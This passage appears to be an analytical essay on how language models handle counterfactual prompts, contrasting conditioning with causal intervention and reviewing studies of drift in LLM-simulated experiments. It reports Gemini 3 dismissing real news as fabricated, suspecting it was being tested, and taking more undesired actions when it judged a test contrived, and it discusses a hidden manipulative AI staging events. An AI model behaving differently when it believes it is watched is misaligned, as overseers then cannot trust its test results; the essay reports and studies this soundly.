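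Training only on older data has a similar limitation. A model whose data stopped in 2019 would have no records that contradict the war, but the war would still be evidence about 2019. Hubinger and colleagues add that less data would make the model less useful. Researchers have nonetheless built such models for historical work. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text published before 1931. Literary scholars might want these models to explore questions such as how modernism would have developed without James Joyce. The alternative is to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, but Wilkens cites a benchmark study in which no existing method made models behave as if they had never seen the data.

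The model's own existence can also lead to unwanted inferences. A model that conditions on having been built might make every history end with its own creation, even one that begins with a nuclear war. Under an intervention on the war, whether anyone built the model would be recomputed along with the war's other consequences.

### The same readings in a real model

Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025, has interpreted real events in much the same range of ways. Its training data ended earlier, and it often assumed the year was still 2024. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes its displayed reasoning. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found recent news and described it as looking like an alternate reality or satire. In answer to other questions, it suggested that the search results were simulated, that it was being tested, or that the user wanted predictions.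 *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that, while editing a nonfiction newsletter about recent AI developments, the model treated it as a "purely fictional scenario". According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed the model articles and images from 2025, it insisted they were fabricated.

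These are anecdotes, and the reasoning a model displays may not match what determines its answer. In the February 2026 examples, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. Still, the examples show that a real model can come up with these explanations when a text conflicts with its data, even if the text is true.

Some evidence suggests that such readings also affect what a model does next. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* (2026) found that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions in tests when it reasoned that the situation was contrived. It typically treated the test as a puzzle with an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without real consequences. Simulations of social behaviour may have a related problem. Wilkens reports a study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 identified the underlying experiment in 53% of the cases examined. When the researchers enforced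 stricter rules, including that the models shouldn't be able to guess the hypothesis, many effects from earlier simulations did not appear.

### What Hubinger and colleagues say about causal conditionals

Hubinger and colleagues often use the word "counterfactual", but usually to mean a world that a model infers from its prompt, not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. They mostly try to control the unwanted inferences by choosing better conditions.

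They discuss training with rewards in the same terms. If a model gets a reward of 1 when its predicted camera image contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximising the reward amounts to conditioning on a cat being in the picture. A reward for images that people find beautiful is harder to interpret, and it can also bring in a history that nobody asked for. It might correspond to a world more beautiful than the training data suggest, or to one where somebody is trying to please the rater.

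Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes, has been suggested for a separate problem, which is that a predictor might consider how its predictions affect the world and choose self-fulfilling ones. The paper suggests that a predictor with a causal decision theory would ignore the effects that run through correlations with other predictors rather than through causes. It also suggests that controlling which decision theory a model learns would be extremely difficult. Even with that control, the proposal only addresses how a predictor treats its own output and wouldn't make it treat a user's prompt as an intervention.

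They come closer to interventions on the world when they discuss interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They would be "particularly excited" by tools that let people intervene directly in a model's understanding of the world, for instance to produce counterfactual histories. They expect such tools to resolve several of their main concerns, but don't consider them strictly necessary. They also leave open whether any conditionals besides observation conditionals are usable, and what happens if people fix a model's internal states instead of its inputs.

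### Conditioning effects and plain errors

A model may also give a strange answer to a counterfactual prompt because it lacks information or reasons badly, and it would then probably go wrong under an interventional reading too. Suppose that, in the store example, a model gives a shopper who faces a high price a 0.58 probability of buying. The correct answer is 0.50 if the price is treated as evidence and 0.35 if it is imposed. For an imposed price, the model is therefore 0.23 too high. Conditioning accounts for 0.15 of this, and the other 0.08 is a plain error, perhaps because the model overestimates how much people buy in upmarket stores. Getting the model to treat the price as imposed would remove the 0.15, but it wouldn't correct the mistaken belief about upmarket stores.

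In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told the magazine *Wired* that this hadn't happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* reports *Wired*'s explanation that the model's training data ended before the event. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus describes how ChatGPT then attributed the confusion to things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. This resembles back inference, since the model was explaining why somebody would ask about an event missing from its data. But the user wanted to know what had actually happened, so the remedy was a web search, and treating the capture as imposed would not have helped.

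Poor reasoning can also look like a hidden inference. In *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), Jermyn imagines a prompt that should prevent the industrial revolution. The model writes a history that leads to industry anyway, and aeroplanes still appear later because they were so common in its training data. A predictor that conditioned correctly would not make this mistake. Reading the prompt as an intervention wouldn't prevent it, because the model would still have to work out what follows from the change, which is the step it got wrong.

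Some unwanted differences come from the wording of the edit. Yang and colleagues call an intervention on a patient's gender ill-defined, because more than one edited prompt could express it. Until the user decides what else should stay the same, there is no single correct answer to compare with the model's.

It can be hard to tell an error from an inference. Hubinger and colleagues propose an experiment in which a model receives an excerpt from a textbook on electromagnetism, edited so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with science fiction because it inferred that the author was a novelist. It might work out the physics of seven dimensions, which is what someone trying to impose the change would want. Or it might continue the original textbook as if nothing had changed. In that case, the model could have memorised the book and failed to use the new number, or it could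 have sensibly inferred that the seven was a misprint, since that is the most likely explanation in an otherwise ordinary textbook.

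## Would answering as if the change were imposed be what we want?

Many ordinary prompts would be useless without back inference, even though it can spoil a counterfactual prompt. When someone types the title of a report to get the rest of it, the model needs to infer what kind of document has such a title. Authors often choose a title after writing the text, in which case the title is an effect of the content and evidence about it, just as mud is evidence of rain.

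Suppose a predictor treated the title as imposed from outside. That would remove the arrow from the content to the title, so

P(content | do(title = "a full solution")) = P(content)

The title would then give no information about the content, not even about its subject. The model might as well continue with a page picked at random from its training data, perhaps a recipe or a football report, under a heading about AI alignment. Conditioning on the title rules out the recipe. (Sometimes the title really does come first, as when students answer an essay question that an examiner drew from a hat. The title is then a cause of the content, and the two readings agree.)

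A heading can also be evidence of quality. Suppose 5% of the documents on some subject contain strong research, and a respected institute's name appears on 40% of these and on 2% of the rest. The name then raises the probability of strong research to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.51

If somebody prints the same name on a document chosen at random, the probability stays at 0.05.

Hubinger and colleagues relied on this in early 2023, when they added ARC's name to the heading they gave GPT-3.5. They concluded that conditioning on situations in which people would do better research can produce output that at least seems better. They kept the first sample each time. But an earlier example of theirs used a future date instead of ARC's name, and they dropped it when further tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real. Two samples from a model this old can illustrate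 the idea but can't show how well it works.

They also suggest adding more evidence when a prompt could be mistaken for a joke. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" might be an April Fools' post, so a user could add that it was online on several other days, that experts had analysed it in detail, and that alignment researchers had signed statements endorsing it. These details help only as evidence, and endorsements imposed from outside would be no better evidence about the textbook than forged ones.

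### Prompts that contain both a change and evidence

Whether the model should treat a prompt's content as an imposed change or as evidence depends on what the user wants, and some prompts need both treatments at once. If a shopkeeper asks what a higher price would do, the model should treat the price as imposed. But it should treat a description of an author as an expert as evidence, because the user who wrote it wants expert work.

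Besides a nuclear war, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or an "AI winter", in which interest and funding dry up. Any of these would slow AI development, making it more likely that humans wrote any research that follows. For example, a prompt might state that AI development was halted in 2027 and then introduce some excellent safety research from the following decade.

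Let x be the halt, z the quality of the research, and Y its content. A user who wants to know what today's world would produce after a halt is asking for

P(Y | do(x), z) = P(Y and z | do(x)) / P(z | do(x))

The model should first impose the halt and leave everything before it unchanged. Then, within the altered world, it should condition on the research being excellent.

An example with invented numbers shows why each clause needs its own treatment. Suppose governments already take the risks of AI seriously with probability 0.2. If they do, they halt AI development with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.05. After a halt, excellent research appears with probability 0.3 if governments took the risks seriously and 0.1 if they didn't.

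| Halt | Quality of the research | Probability that governments already took the risks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Observed | 0.88 |
| Observed | Imposed | 0.71 |
| Imposed | Observed | 0.43 |
| Imposed | Imposed | 0.20 |

If the model treats both clauses as observations, it will mostly describe research from a world that was cautious all along. If it treats both as imposed, governments stay as they were, but "excellent" becomes a label applied to ordinary work. The user wants the row with 0.43, which treats the halt as imposed and the quality of the research as observed. This is still higher than 0.20, because excellent research is more likely where governments care about it. To prevent that inference too, the user can add that governments were as indifferent as ever before the halt. The quality of the research then can't change the model's estimate of how much they cared, just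 as the price added no information about a store already known to be upmarket.

The same distinction affects the danger from a hidden, manipulative AI. Suppose such an AI exists with probability 0.001 and would be certain to stage both the halt and the research. Without it, the probability of a halt is 0.01, and the probability of excellent research after a halt is 0.1. If the model treats everything as observed, the AI's probability rises to

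(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.50

If the halt is imposed, it is not evidence of the AI, so the factor of 0.01 drops out and the result is about 0.01. Human researchers still get their extra years. But the halt can't remove an AI that was already there. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that conditioning on the future can't push the risk below the probability that such an AI exists today. And if the research is too good for people to have done even with the extra time, it will still be evidence of the AI.

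### Two kinds of "if"

English grammar already marks something like the difference between observing and imposing. The philosopher Ernest Adams drew attention to it with a pair of sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which Khoo, in *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, gives in their usual form:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

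Most people accept the first sentence, which is an indicative conditional. We know that somebody shot Kennedy, so if we learned that it wasn't Oswald, we would infer another gunman. The second is a subjunctive conditional, and most people who think Oswald acted alone reject it. They imagine the day going as it did until Oswald fails to fire, and nobody else is there to take the shot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's own sentences were slightly different, and he called them justified or unjustified because he didn't think conditionals could be true or false.

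Adams held that we judge an indicative conditional by supposing its first half and judging the conditional probability of its second half. Edgington notes in *Counterfactuals* (2008) that this theory has become quite popular. Adams also extended it to subjunctives, but few philosophers have followed him in this.

"Suppose the price were twice as high" is a subjunctive, so it would be convenient if subjunctives always asked about interventions. They don't.

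### Small miracles

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example about two men, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But one could also argue that Jim is too proud to ask after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls the second argument backtracking, because it revises the past to explain the change. He thinks both answers can be right in different contexts. Counterfactuals are vague, and we usually settle the vagueness by holding the past fixed, but in some conversations we can temporarily shift to backtracking. Phrases like "would have to have been" are a sign of this shift.

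If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws together allow only one future, so changing an event while holding the past fixed means breaking the laws. Lewis's example is President Nixon pressing a button that would start a nuclear war, which he didn't do. For Nixon to press it, Lewis proposes a "tiny miracle", such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain shortly beforehand. After that, events follow the laws again and the missiles launch.

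To get this result, Lewis ranks possible worlds by four rules, in order of importance. The first is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws, the second is to match actual history exactly for as long as possible, and the third is to avoid even small violations. The fourth is that rough similarity afterwards counts for little or nothing. This last rule answers the objection that a second tiny miracle could stop the signal on its way to the missiles, leaving a world much more like ours than one after a nuclear war. The match would still be imperfect (Nixon's fingerprints would be on the button, for instance), and under the fourth rule an imperfect match doesn't justify an extra miracle.

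*Counterfactuals and temporal direction* points out that banning miracles altogether would also solve this problem. But in a deterministic world, Nixon could then press the button only if the past had been different all the way back. Lewis thinks this much backtracking would make counterfactuals useless, since we know too little to work out what such a past would be like. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's own rules fail to keep the past fixed in many ordinary cases, because of how irreversible physical processes behave.

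Even Lewis doesn't keep the past fixed right up to the change. If someone had struck a match that was lying a foot from the striking surface, the match would have needed time to get there. So he allows a short "transition period" in which history starts to differ. This lasts a moment for a match, but it could last years for something like a halt to AI development.

### How was AI development halted?

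The notation do(x) doesn't specify how x comes about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher of science James Woodward gives four conditions that an intervention on X must meet to reveal how X affects Y. The intervention must be the only cause of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and neither must anything that causes the intervention. It must also leave Y's other causes unchanged. A placebo effect breaks the second condition, because being given a pill helps patients recover regardless of what the pill contains.

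Here X is the halt and Y is later safety research, and we compare three ways of stopping AI development at the start of 2027.

A treaty would require history to change well before 2027, because governments would need time to negotiate it. It would probably come with inspections and perhaps with money for safety research, which would affect the research directly. Public alarm about AI could lead to both the treaty and better research. So a treaty is a realistic way to halt AI development but a poor intervention by Woodward's standards.

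If the halt is caused by an accident, the imagined history can depart from the real one later. Suppose an earthquake destroys the main chip factories. Everything can stay the same until shortly beforehand, and the halt is no evidence about anyone's politics. But safety researchers need chips for their experiments too. Hospitals and carmakers would also run short, and governments might spend the next few years on the economy instead of AI. The halt would also end once the factories reopened, unless something else kept it going.

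Even an unexplained miracle, the cleanest option in theory, would have side effects. If every large training run failed from 1 January and nothing else changed, there would be no earlier political shift or chip shortage to account for. But engineers would find that programs that worked in December no longer did, and some of the best safety researchers might leave their own work to find out why. They would be reacting to the strange manner of the halt, not to the halt itself, so this breaks the same condition as the placebo. The user could also impose that nobody finds the failures odd, but then the researchers would not be much like the real ones whose work the user wanted to see.

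Hubinger and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which people in a simulated world might notice inconsistencies, work out that they are in a simulation, and try to influence the world outside. A model could prevent the simulated people from noticing, but the researchers warn that this may make it hard to keep the simulation accurate. Even in a consistent world, people can become suspicious if the condition is unlikely enough. For example, if a company made its decisions by simulating interviews with Bill Gates, the simulated Gates might realise what his answers were for. The model may also find another explanation for the imposed change. Given a video that subtly breaks the laws of physics, it might treat the video as part of an animated film.

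Under Lewis's rules, a miracle that made training runs fail in many buildings at once would also be a poor choice, because he most wants to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. One small miracle that led lawfully to the halt would be better, whether in the brain of a president who goes on to champion a treaty or in a geological fault under the chip factories. If either could cause the halt, the fault is better by Lewis's second rule, because history then matches ours for longer. But someone who asks whether a halt would help safety research probably doesn't mean one caused by an earthquake.

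An imposed change doesn't need a physically possible cause. Woodward's example is the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Any real process that moved the moon might well disturb the tides in some other way. We can still say what would happen if only the moon's pull changed, because Newton's theory lets us calculate it. But nobody has a comparable theory of how research communities respond to a halt that has no cause. A predictor would have to extrapolate from its training data, in which halts have causes and people talk about them.

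### The case for changing the past

The alternative is to keep the laws and let the past differ. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) give a general way to do this with causal models and illustrate it with a firing squad. A court orders an execution, a captain gives the signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Suppose rifleman A hadn't shot. If we impose the change, the captain still signals, rifleman B still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, A could only have held fire because there was no signal, so B didn't shoot either and the prisoner is alive. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) find the same difference between the two methods in an example with two production lines that share a stop signal. They say the choice depends on whether the question is about an outside manipulation or an alternative history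 in which everything works as usual.

Backtracking doesn't always give one answer, as a small numerical model from von Kügelgen and colleagues shows. It has three variables:

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

The U's stand for background conditions. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? An intervention on Y leaves X at 1, so Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Someone who backtracks has to explain why Y was higher. If U₂ was higher by 1, Z is again 3. If X was higher by 1, Z = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. If U₂ and X were each higher by 0.5, Z is 3.5.

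To choose between these, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds given the actual one, usually one that favours small changes. They also mention the extreme option of ignoring what actually happened and using the original probabilities of the backgrounds. That turns backtracking into plain conditioning, which gives a purchase probability of 0.50 at the high price in the store example. So a predictor that conditions on a counterfactual prompt may be backtracking much further than a person would.

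A user can also limit the backtracking directly. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) describes a method in which the modeller picks which background conditions may change and holds the rest at their actual values. For the treaty, that could mean letting politics differ while keeping the number and skill of safety researchers the same. If too few conditions may change, the supposed change becomes impossible and the question has no answer. An intervention never has this problem, because it can override any law.

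There is a good case for backtracking of this limited kind. It keeps the imagined world coherent, so people have reasons for what they do and nothing happens that they would find inexplicable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that such worlds stay closer to the observed data. This seems especially important for a language model, whose training data includes a great deal about treaties and earthquakes but only fiction about miracles. A change with an explanation may also be a smaller change to history. A halt caused by a treaty requires some politicians to have acted differently, whereas a halt without a cause requires computers everywhere to stop obeying physics. Historians seem to reason in a similar way. The philosopher Julian Reiss, whom von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, argues that historical counterfactuals backtrack, and that historians only consider altered conditions that were likely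 at the time.

But backtracking is a bad guide to what an action would achieve. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that it can give identical answers for models with different causal structures, such as X causing Y, Y causing X, or a common cause of both. Someone deciding whether to change X needs to know which of these is true. Ordinary speakers seem to recognize this limit. In psychological research that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, but most didn't when asked about its effects.

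It would be better to name the means of bringing about the halt than to ask for "a halt, as if imposed". A government considering a treaty should have the model treat the government's decision to propose one as imposed, and let the negotiations, the inspections and the halt follow from that decision. The answer then includes the effects that made the treaty a poor intervention on the halt. They belong there because the government can't have the halt without them.

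## Do language models draw these inferences when one detail is changed?

Companies and social scientists already ask language models large numbers of "what if" questions. They describe a person in a prompt, show the simulated person a product, a message or a chatbot, and record the reaction. Then they repeat this with the same description and a different product. They don't want the model to backtrack, because in a real trial a coin flip decides which version a participant sees, so the participant's past is the same either way.

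Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026; not the Lin who refitted the heart-disease model) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that an experiment on simulated people is really an observational study. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches, one who discusses his exercise in technical terms and one who uses general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may make the man a serious athlete when he talks to the technical coach and less active when he talks to the other. If the man prefers the second coach, that coach may be more helpful, or the less active man may be easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person "user drift". Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found that changing a product's price also changed simulated customers' demographics and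 past purchases.

### Why a later treatment can change an earlier life

A real participant's background is fixed before the experiment begins, even though the researcher records only a few facts about it. A language model is given a few facts and the treatment, and generates other details about the person only when a question requires them. Because the treatment is already in the prompt, it can influence those details, such as the person's religion or schooling.

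Let L be the facts in the prompt, X the person's full set of attributes, A the treatment and Y the response. E means an average, and Y(a) is the response if the experimenter assigns treatment a. A real trial and a simulated one then measure different things:

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L)

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L)

The sums run over all possible values of X. The population in the first line is the same for every treatment, while the population in the second depends on the treatment. This is the same difference between adjustment and conditioning as before, now among people who share the facts in L.

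Lin and colleagues show that if half the people get each treatment, the true effect equals the observed effect minus an average selection bias. In the store example, where half the shoppers face each price, this bias is the 24-point gap between the observed effect of a high price and the effect of imposing one.

### Questions whose answers should stay the same

Nobody can see X directly, so Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people about things the treatment cannot change, such as their race. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. If the answers differ between the two conditions, the model has probably simulated different people.

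The researchers measure the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that after one statement a simulated person is a Republican 50% of the time, a Democrat 30% and an independent 20%, and after another statement the figures are 35%, 45% and 20%. The distance is

0.5 × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.15

A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no answer in common.

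The study covered six models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B, two versions of Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. For most of them, the researchers took the age and sex of 100 real people from existing datasets and ran 30 trials per person under each condition. For Gemini 3 Flash, they used only 10 people and five trials because of the computing cost.

In the survey, the simulated person first read one of two statements about immigration. One was about national security and the strain on public resources, and the other was about immigrants filling essential jobs. The main question was how high a priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. The check questions covered citizenship, race, party, ideology and five other policy priorities. In the other experiments, the simulated person asked for a book or a film from a chatbot, which had instructions to talk about one title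 favourably or unfavourably. After several turns, the person said how likely they were to read or watch it. Each question went into its own copy of the conversation, so no answer could affect another.

Before any repair, the check answers differed substantially between conditions for most models. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but Gemma-3-4B drifted much more. Drift varied more between models in the book and film experiments, and GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B hardly drifted in the film experiment. The leading statements barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's answers about immigration. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to its training to stay neutral on sensitive topics, though the small sample may have contributed.

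### Noise, refusals and opinions that really move

Some of the measured distance is noise, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a simulated person answers a yes-or-no question at random under both conditions, so the true distance is zero. The measured distance will still average about 0.10 with 30 answers per condition, and about 0.25 with five, as for Gemini 3 Flash. Averaging over many people doesn't remove this noise, because a distance is never negative and the errors can't cancel.

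The noise also shrinks when answers become more predictable. If the simulated person says yes 95% of the time, 30 answers per condition give an average distance of only about 0.04. A more detailed description probably makes the person more predictable, so the measured distance could fall as the researchers add details, even if there was never any drift. Running the same condition twice and measuring the distance between the two runs would give a baseline for the noise.

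Refusals can hide drift or inflate it. The researchers counted any answer outside the listed options as "unknown", and GPT-OSS-20B often refused to answer demographic questions. If 80% of the answers are "unknown" under both conditions and the distance among the remaining answers is 0.15, the measured distance is 0.03. If a model refuses more often under one condition, the difference in refusals counts as drift.

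The traits used as checks also vary in how fixed they are. A statement about immigration can't change anyone's race, but one that mentions national security could make a real person give terrorism a higher priority, and it might even affect how conservative they say they are. A change in those answers is therefore weaker evidence of a changed past. The safest checks can also be the least sensitive. In the book experiment, some models gave similar demographic answers under both conditions even though the estimated effect of the chatbot was still changing as the researchers added details.

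### Filling in the person first

The back-door criterion suggests fixing this by stating the missing attributes before the treatment, so that the treatment reveals less about the person. Lin and colleagues get these attributes by asking the simulated person for them after the treatment, under both conditions, and picking one answer at random from all the trials. The random pick gives both conditions equal influence over the description. They add the answer to the description, use the same description for both conditions, and start a new conversation. They repeat the procedure until the distance falls below a threshold or the budget runs out.

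They added two details at a time. The first six were general: region, income, education, marital status, religion and attendance at services. They then added 20 answers to questions that another model had written for the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants, or what kind of book they like best.

In the survey, the general details at first increased the distance for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3. Religion was an exception and seemed to reduce the distance for many models in all three experiments. The topic-specific details then reduced the distance further until it levelled off. Results were more mixed for books and films. Gemma-4-31B clearly improved on both, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B on books, and both versions of Qwen3 on films, but GPT-OSS-20B changed little. The estimated treatment effects also shifted over the first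 few rounds and then settled.

Lin and colleagues compare the early increase to a known problem in statistics, where adjusting for only some variables can make confounding worse. The increase could occur, for example, because drifts in opposite directions stop cancelling. Suppose the security statement makes a model 10 percentage points more likely to write a Southerner as a Republican and 10 points less likely to write a Northeasterner as one. If the description doesn't state a region and the two groups are equally common, the party figures don't change. Once it specifies a region, each simulated person has a distance of 0.10.

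The settling of the effects is encouraging but has more than one possible explanation. One of the added details is whether the person thinks the country's borders are secure. Someone described as saying "no" may be harder to sway on immigration, so the estimated effect could change because the description nearly determines the answer rather than because drift has gone. Lin and colleagues also warn that each added detail can narrow the simulated population. In the survey with Gemma-4-31B, some check answers changed overall from round to round, so the two conditions may have become more alike while both moved away from the people the researchers started with.

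Another risk is that a detail may result from the treatment. The list for books and films includes the person's mood today, which a gloomy chatbot could lower. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a severe form of this problem in simulators that learn from conversations labelled after they ended. In its example, users buy one item 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. The old sales agent offered both equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A new agent that always offers the better item should succeed 80% of the time. But the simulator fixes the outcome at the start using the old rate, so the new agent still succeeds only 50% of the time. Similarly, if the old agent's poor answers caused users to be labelled "frustrated", a simulated user with that label will get angry even with an agent that makes no mistakes.

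### Do stronger models drift more?

Lin and colleagues suggest that drift is a natural result of being good at inference. Their main evidence is that the two smallest models hardly drifted in the film experiment. They also tested how well models retain the description of the person they are playing, by asking for its details again after the conversation about books. Gemma-4-31B retained the most and also responded best to the repair, while GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B retained the least.

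With six models, the link between strength and drift is at best a hypothesis. It makes sense, because a model that updates only halfway on a high price will also change its assumptions about the store only halfway. But Gemma-3-4B's results don't fit. It was the smallest model, yet it drifted most in the survey, and with books it responded better to the repair than the much larger Qwen3 models did. GPT-OSS-20B's small distance in the film experiment may reveal little about its inferences, because its refusals were a problem there. Memory isn't a direct measure of inference either, since a model could forget the stated age and still invent an athlete.

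### People with no preference

The repair gives the simulated person definite attributes, but many real people have no view on many things. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether saying that a user has no preference works as well as stating a preference. They changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and asked whether the user would take a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. The description either left out colour, stated a preference for one kind of colour, or said the user had no consistent leaning. If the user has no preference, the probability of choosing each case shouldn't change with the user's attitude to risk, though it needn't be one half.

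They ran this on 477 synthetic "worlds", test cases whose artificial rules make the changed trait irrelevant to the other choice. Some of these paired patience with a preference about sound instead of risk with colour. They counted a choice as shifting if the total variation distance exceeded 0.15. They read the probabilities directly from five openly available models, so sampling noise doesn't inflate their distances as it does those of Lin and colleagues.

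| Description of the other preference | Synthetic worlds that shifted | Separate test items that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| States a definite preference | 0–3.6% | At most 1 in 320 comparisons |
| States that there is no preference | 37.7–76.3% | 51–81% |

The ranges cover the five models in each test. The separate items were 160 newly written questions. Ren and colleagues call the difference between the two rows the "neutrality gap", and it varied with the subject. When the choice was between equally saturated red and blue, two models hardly shifted, while two others shifted on more than four-fifths of the questions.

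When the description includes a statement that the user has no colour preference, a predictor that conditioned correctly should infer little or nothing from the user's attitude to risk about which case they would pick. So the gap is at least partly an error, because the models failed to use that statement. But the underlying association seems to be the same as before. In the synthetic worlds, where models shifted both with and without the neutral statement, they shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases.

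The error can distort an experiment. In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, simulated investors with no colour preference chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the prompt said that the brochure colours were random. A high appetite for risk raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points on average when that fund had the vivid brochure, and by 69.5 points when the researchers swapped the colours. The difference came from three of the five models. Asking a model whether it has understood does not rule out the error. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B correctly identified the colour preference as neutral at least 97% of the time and still had large gaps between the two colour arrangements.

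Ren and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, between the description of risk and the part where the model weighs the options. This cut the unwanted shift by 72% to 88%. But the model uses the same route when risk is supposed to matter. Blocking the most influential fifth of the attention units reduced the average distance from 0.328 to 0.096, but also removed about half of the intended effect on questions about risk. Stating a definite preference instead adds a signal strong enough to outweigh the influence of risk. On Qwen3-32B, stating one of these preferences also reduced the intended effect of the changed trait to 82% of its usual size.

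This supports the repair by Lin and colleagues in cases where a person has definite views, but it also strengthens the worry that added details can change the effect under study. Ren and colleagues test whether models follow a description and don't compare the answers with real people's choices.

Other shifts go in the opposite direction from real data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, studied simulated users of recommendation services, whose "activity" setting should only affect how long they browse. Raising it made them accept films and CDs further from their stated tastes. In one simulator, average satisfaction with films rose from 3.18 to 7.44, and it rose almost as much when most of the recommendations were poor. In the real ratings data, more active users gave lower ratings on average, although the correlation was weak for CDs. This doesn't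 prove that active users are stricter, since they may run out of films they love, but a predictor that had learned from this data should not have made them easier to please. Kim and colleagues think the instruction to keep browsing overrides the user's tastes, which is a different fault from inferring too much about who the user is.

### Comparisons with real experiments

Even without drift, a simulation could give the wrong effect, because a model may simulate the right person and still predict that person's reaction incorrectly. Several 2026 studies compare simulated effects with real ones, and together they suggest that drift is only part of the problem.

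One approach is to leave as little as possible unstated. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used "digital twins", simulated copies of real participants built from their answers to 500 survey questions. Each description ran to about 127,000 characters. The experiments compared opt-in with opt-out wording for organ donation and green energy, with 600 people in each. GPT-5.4's estimates of the effect, −0.28 and −0.20, were still substantially biased. Drift is a less likely explanation for this bias when the descriptions specify so much about each person, though 500 answers may still omit the attribute that matters.

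Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found errors of another kind. They used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 participants in a real study of 11 climate messages across 62 countries, based on the participants' own profiles. The models missed the real treatment effects by about 9 percentage points on average. Two simple regressions trained on the human data missed by about 4, even though they predicted individual answers only slightly better than the models. The models did worst on actions, as opposed to beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini.

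To find the source of the errors, Li and Ji kept the profiles fixed and rewrote three of the messages. When they reversed a message's argument, the simulated attitudes generally moved accordingly, but the simulated actions followed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one message, barely changed it for another and increased it by 8 points for the third. These are mistakes about how a message affects people, and keeping the simulated person perfectly stable would not correct them. But the profiles left many details unstated, so drift may have added to the errors, and we can't tell from the study how much.

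Marketing tests on real customers point to exaggeration as well. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past tests of advertising material with 1,000 simulated customers each. Giving the same customers both versions, instead of splitting them into two groups, raised the share of tests with the right direction from 65% to 70%, but the predicted effects remained much too large. This design removes chance differences between the two groups' profiles, but the model may still fill in unstated details differently for each version. In 16 of the tests, the researchers had the model predict customers' behaviour before the experiment and used its errors to correct its later predictions. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 77. Such a large gain suggests that much of the error was a general tendency to overestimate responses, which a correction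 can reduce without identifying hidden attributes.

Corrections of this kind need real data. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) argues that nobody can verify that simulated responses are a valid substitute for human ones when the treatment is truly new, which is when a simulation would be most useful.

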